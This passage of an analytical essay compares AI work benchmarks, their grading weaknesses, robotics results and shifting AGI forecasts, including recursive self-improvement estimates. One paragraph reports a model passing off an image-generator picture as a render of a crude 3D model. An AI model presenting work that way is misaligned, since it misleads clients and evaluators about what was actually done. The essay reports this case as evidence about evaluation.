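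The grading rules have less predictable effects. A GDPval deliverable that is usable but slightly worse than the expert's loses, so the standard is not obviously lower than the RLI's. But disagreement between graders pushes GDPval scores towards the middle. Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If there were no ties and every expert were equally likely to err on any comparison, experts would be wrong about 18% of the time, and a model that deserved to win 10% of comparisons would appear to win 24%. GPT-4o scored only 12.5%, so experts must make fewer mistakes when the difference is obvious, but some of this distortion probably remains.

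RLI evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because agreement is easy when almost every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves. Evaluators' judgement also matters far more when a model passes 41% of projects than when it passes 2.5%.

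File types are probably the most important difference between GDPval and the RLI. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the RLI is weighted towards projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening. Early successes on the RLI included written reports, logos, sound effects and interactive charts. Failures were common in architecture, game development and web development, where a worker has to look at the product, operate it and notice what is wrong.

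An experiment on GDPval supports this explanation. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which the model would have seen if it had inspected the files. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them. The share of attempts in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points.

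The results of the two benchmarks were therefore compatible in February. Models could produce good documents for many occupations but did poorly on most multimedia projects, so they covered many subjects but few kinds of product. RLI scores since then show that the limit on kinds of product is weakening. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the hardest remaining projects involve many files that must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side.

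### What graders notice

Experts who compare deliverables judge their appearance as well as their content. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and following instructions, but Opus had the higher overall score. Good formatting is part of professional work, but a client who cares mainly about correct figures might rank the two models differently. The comparisons were also not fully blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

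Experts took more than an hour on average to make each GDPval comparison, while RLI evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge projects that had taken freelancers days. That may be enough to spot a missing file, but some faults are harder to find. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to have been produced from a 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and evaluators had to open the 3D file to discover that the model was crude and misshapen.

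Models are worse than people at such checks. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it to pass about as many deliverables from older models as people did. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but overstated the newest ones' pass rates by more than a factor of two. An automated score can therefore be useful for comparing models but a poor measure of how much work they can finish.

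### Partial credit and finished work

A model may meet most of a task's requirements and still produce work the client can't use. If an agent fills in nine fields of a tax form correctly but enters the wrong income in the tenth, it might score 90% on a benchmark that gives partial credit, but it would score zero on one that requires full completion.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports models' average scores and pass rates on 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, averages 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra averages 73.1% and passes 42.6%.

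The same distinction matters for computer use, which METR found to be about two years behind software in 2025. If a benchmark such as OSWorld 2.0 gives credit for partly completed tasks, its score is not the share of tasks finished.

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict rule to an unusually wide range of tasks. It uses descriptions of apps, products and business processes to build simulated versions of them, covering 90 domains and 354 subdomains. An agent has to use the software's tools to carry out requests, and in many tasks it also has to talk to a simulated user. On most tasks, the agent passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist.

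In tests on 644 of the harder tasks in June and July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 58.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 57.1% and the open model GLM-5.2 56.8%. The checklists average about ten items. An agent that satisfied each item 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all the items in a ten-item task about 60% of the time, so agents with these pass rates could still be getting most of the details right.

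Models with almost the same total had different strengths. On 60 scheduling, allocation and similar problems, Sol passed 65.0% and GLM-5.2 passed 26.7%. On 200 tasks that began with a single detailed request, GLM-5.2 passed 69.0% and Sol passed 59.0%. Sonnet 5 passed about 60% of both consumer and business tasks but only 48.1% of general employee tasks, compared with 58.5% for GPT-5.5.

Shen and colleagues also classified the errors of one model, Claude Opus 4.7. Poor planning accounted for 36.7% of them, and failures of self-monitoring, such as giving up too early, accounted for another 31.0%. Mistakes in using tools were much less common. The self-monitoring failures fit the prediction by Mineault, Griffiths and Escola that models would be weak at monitoring their own work.

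The benchmark covers many domains but gives limited evidence about each one. The harder set has only one multi-turn task per subdomain, which the researchers chose because it needed the longest sequence of tool calls. A language model wrote the tasks before people edited them, and another language model played the user and graded most of the results. The Center for AI Safety's experience with automated judges is a reason to trust the ranking more than the percentages. The benchmark also has no human scores, so we can't tell from Sonnet 5's pass rate of 58.5% whether it is better or worse than a competent office worker.

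### Work that is hard to specify

All of these benchmarks are limited to tasks that someone can write down. GDPval excludes work that requires extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The RLI excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that involves a client or a team, and its researchers kept fewer than half of the 550 projects they first collected. The RLI also excludes back-end programming, which the models would probably do well, so not every exclusion favours them. But the benchmarks largely leave out the work of finding out what needs doing, which is part of most jobs.

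Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score on such tests would not mean that AI could replace whole digital professions. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers already do with coding agents. That conclusion seems reasonable given how the tests are designed, although the results can't show how much of a job the tests leave out.

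Organisations can test models on their own work, which involves colleagues, habits and background knowledge that outside benchmarks lack. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the RLI but was one of the six models that fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard in Hong's test. A single organisation is a very small sample, but this result suggests that a model can deliver many self-contained projects without yet being an adequate employee.

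### Physical work

The tests above include almost no household chores, although people find many such chores easy. According to Margondai and colleagues, the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. They compare this with a human score of 100%, which they assume because people do these tasks routinely.

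The figure shows how much breadth studies miss when they cover only digital work. It is less useful as a measure of foundation models, because a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to the model controlling it, such as a weak grip or a badly placed camera. A single percentage also does not show whether robots can do a few chores reliably or only occasionally succeed at many.

Newer models may be better at controlling robots. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims substantial progress on robotics evaluations, and thezvi quotes the details in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat other leading general models and most systems built specifically for robots.

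If independent tests confirm that result, it would be an important case of a general model overtaking specialists outside text and images. But it is the developer's own claim, and a rank doesn't show how often the robot succeeded. The simulation also leaves out many of the difficulties of a real kitchen, where objects slip, break and turn up in unexpected places.

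## What forecasters and researchers expect next

Benchmarks measure existing models, so forecasts of how broad or deep later models will be depend partly on judgement. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five types of experts and concludes that none of their forecasts seem especially reliable. Their dates for AGI also refer to different milestones, because some forecasters mean one very deep skill and others mean competence in nearly every job.

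### How the definition changes the date

The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. One milestone the group forecasts is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

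The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events). It uses a much broader definition of AGI, which requires the AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050.

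That date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The implied chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "parity" to mean the point at which firing all the humans in a field would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his and METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast dates for parity in two fields. The table compares forecasts from the first half of 2026.

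| Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | software engineering | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | software engineering | mid-2030 |
| Cotra | AI research | early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | AI research | early 2031 |
| Cotra | AI research and the industry that supports it | mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | AI research, supporting industry and war | late 2034 |
| Panel superforecasters | every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
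| Panel experts | every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

Cotra and Greenblatt each gave one date for a narrow question and another for a broad question, which required more breadth, including physical work such as mining and manufacturing. The date for the broad question was about two and a half years later for Cotra and almost four years later for Greenblatt. Differences in outlook between forecasters can't explain these gaps, because each is between two answers from the same person.

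Even these gaps overstate the expected delay. Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks are about 3.5 years apart. But if research parity arrives before 2035, he expects the broader milestone about 1.75 years later. The figures differ because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, which raises the median total time more than the median time for a single step.

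Differences in the breadth each milestone requires explain much of the spread in forecasts between 2028 and the mid-2030s, but not why the panel's dates are about 15 years later. Greenblatt's median for matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is about 2034, although that milestone requires roughly as much breadth as the panel's AGI and more depth. The panel's cost limit may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably reflects disagreement about how soon skill at AI research will lead to skill at everything else.

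Unusually, the panel question is about when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so a sceptical panel could delay the date. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised an earlier report on the panel for presenting predictions of what panellists would say as probabilities of the events themselves, and the institute changed the wording.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, down from five to ten in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

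### How earlier forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and member of the panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with results and found that most had underestimated progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected, but it reached 94% by September. He had also forecast a score of 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year earlier.

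AI's progress in mathematics surprised researchers most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) were more optimistic and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation may take years.

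Todd's comparison is somewhat biased towards finding that forecasters underestimated progress. He published it in October, when a score could already have passed its forecast for the end of 2026, but a score below its forecast still had time to reach it. That bias can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath. However, the biggest misses were in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Most forecasters had expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

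Although forecasters can be too cautious about benchmark scores, they may have expected too much of AI in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in the companies' real research than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time horizons imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than either forecast had implied.

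Forecasters react to the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that every tracked forecaster who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier, while in 2025 only Todd had. Cotra, for example, predicted in January that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she called that much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. In the full post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she raised her forecast to over 100 hours, even though the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

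### Two paths to general competence

In one scenario, models improve in every domain at once, with the weak domains lagging behind the strong ones. The high correlations between benchmarks and the similar growth rates METR found across several domains support this. If the lag stayed at two years, general competence would arrive about two years after expert-level software engineering.

The lag could also grow. Greenblatt thinks judgement improves mainly through pretraining, except in domains where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning. He also thinks pretraining advances perhaps a half to a third as fast as AI overall. At that rate, judgement would fall another six to eight months behind every year.

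On the other path, AI becomes very good at software and AI research first, and companies then use it to build the abilities it lacks. Breadth could follow quickly even if the first systems were narrow. In Greenblatt's own trials, his agents did what looked like 3–12 months of useful work on large software projects whose results were easy to check. But on a hard AI research task, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, mainly because they were poor at finding and choosing ideas.

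#### Measures of research automation

Much of the evidence for this second path comes from the laboratories. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of their measures:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
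- OpenAI's share of research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive.

None of these directly measures faster AI progress. More code is not necessarily better code, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found that AI sped up programmers by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

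The AI Futures Project turned such estimates into a forecast in August. If U is the current speed-up in coding, U* is the speed-up at which the Automated Coder arrives, and U − 1 doubles every T months, then

months remaining = T × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's values were U = 2, U* = 20 and T = 5 months, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2 would add a year, and doubling T to ten months would add almost two years. So the forecast depends more on whether the growth continues than on exactly how much AI helps now.

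METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate from the public report, so outsiders can't check it. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is also much less clear without the scores of unreleased models.

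The doubling applies to tasks that are easy to measure, so it is good evidence of faster gains in depth but weak evidence of faster gains in judgement or in work that depends on local knowledge.

#### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Faster progress need not be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues use that term for progress that would keep accelerating without more researchers or training compute. In simplified form, their condition is

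r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. They estimate that r is about 1 and c about 6.5, so each point would have to add at least 15% to research effort.

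They estimated the actual gain by assuming the fourfold productivity claim was correct and spreading it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold productivity gain over the same period.

The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole development process. That figure would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%. But they think the fourfold claim is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would add only 4% per point. They expect the gain per point to be rising, so a loop that is too weak now could become strong enough later.

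Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities, since it requires AI to get better at finding more efficient algorithms but not at nursing or management. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in easily checked work, such as mathematics and programming, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow system might still discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in many fields. Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose two necessary parts of training each cost $50 million and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million, and further savings on that part could not bring it below $50 million.

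#### The November update

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. A company with this technology would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median was previously about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

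In these forecasts, broad competence comes very soon after deep skill in AI research, as the second path would imply. The forecasts also depend heavily on METR's report, including METR's judgement about redacted evidence. Zvi thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Will the weak spots disappear?

Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, argues that AI may stay uneven for a long time even if it eventually surpasses people at most things. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gives four reasons:

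- Reinforcement learning works best when success is easy to check, and nobody can quickly score a business strategy.
- Some work depends on context that is hard to give a model. A programmer can paste in a codebase, whereas a university grants manager has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception.
- Some users face adversaries. A scientist's assistant rarely does, but military systems and agents on the open web must deal with people who are trying to mislead them.
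- Physical work is harder to automate, and even jobs that people can do remotely often draw on hands-on experience.

The first two reasons are the most relevant to Morris and colleagues' definition of generality, which excludes physical tasks. Vulnerability to adversaries affects whether people can safely use a model's ability as much as it affects whether the model has that ability.

People who expect the gaps to close reply that developers can train models on whatever the models do badly, and that automated researchers could eventually do this for every weakness. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index show that a very low score can be temporary. Judgement may be trainable too. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments.

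But those research tasks had checkable answers, so they don't address Toner's first point. Greenblatt also finds that good judgement in one domain doesn't currently transfer well to others. If so, developers may have to fill many gaps separately, and a model that learned one university's grant system would still have to learn another's.

Many researchers share some of Yann LeCun's doubt that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. In an October Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, 52.4% thought AGI requires a fundamental discovery and 19.4% were confident that current methods are enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample is small and may not be representative.

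Some respondents who think AGI needs a discovery still expect it soon. In the same survey, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Hassabis thinks that models still need continual learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning, but he expects AGI by 2028 or 2029.
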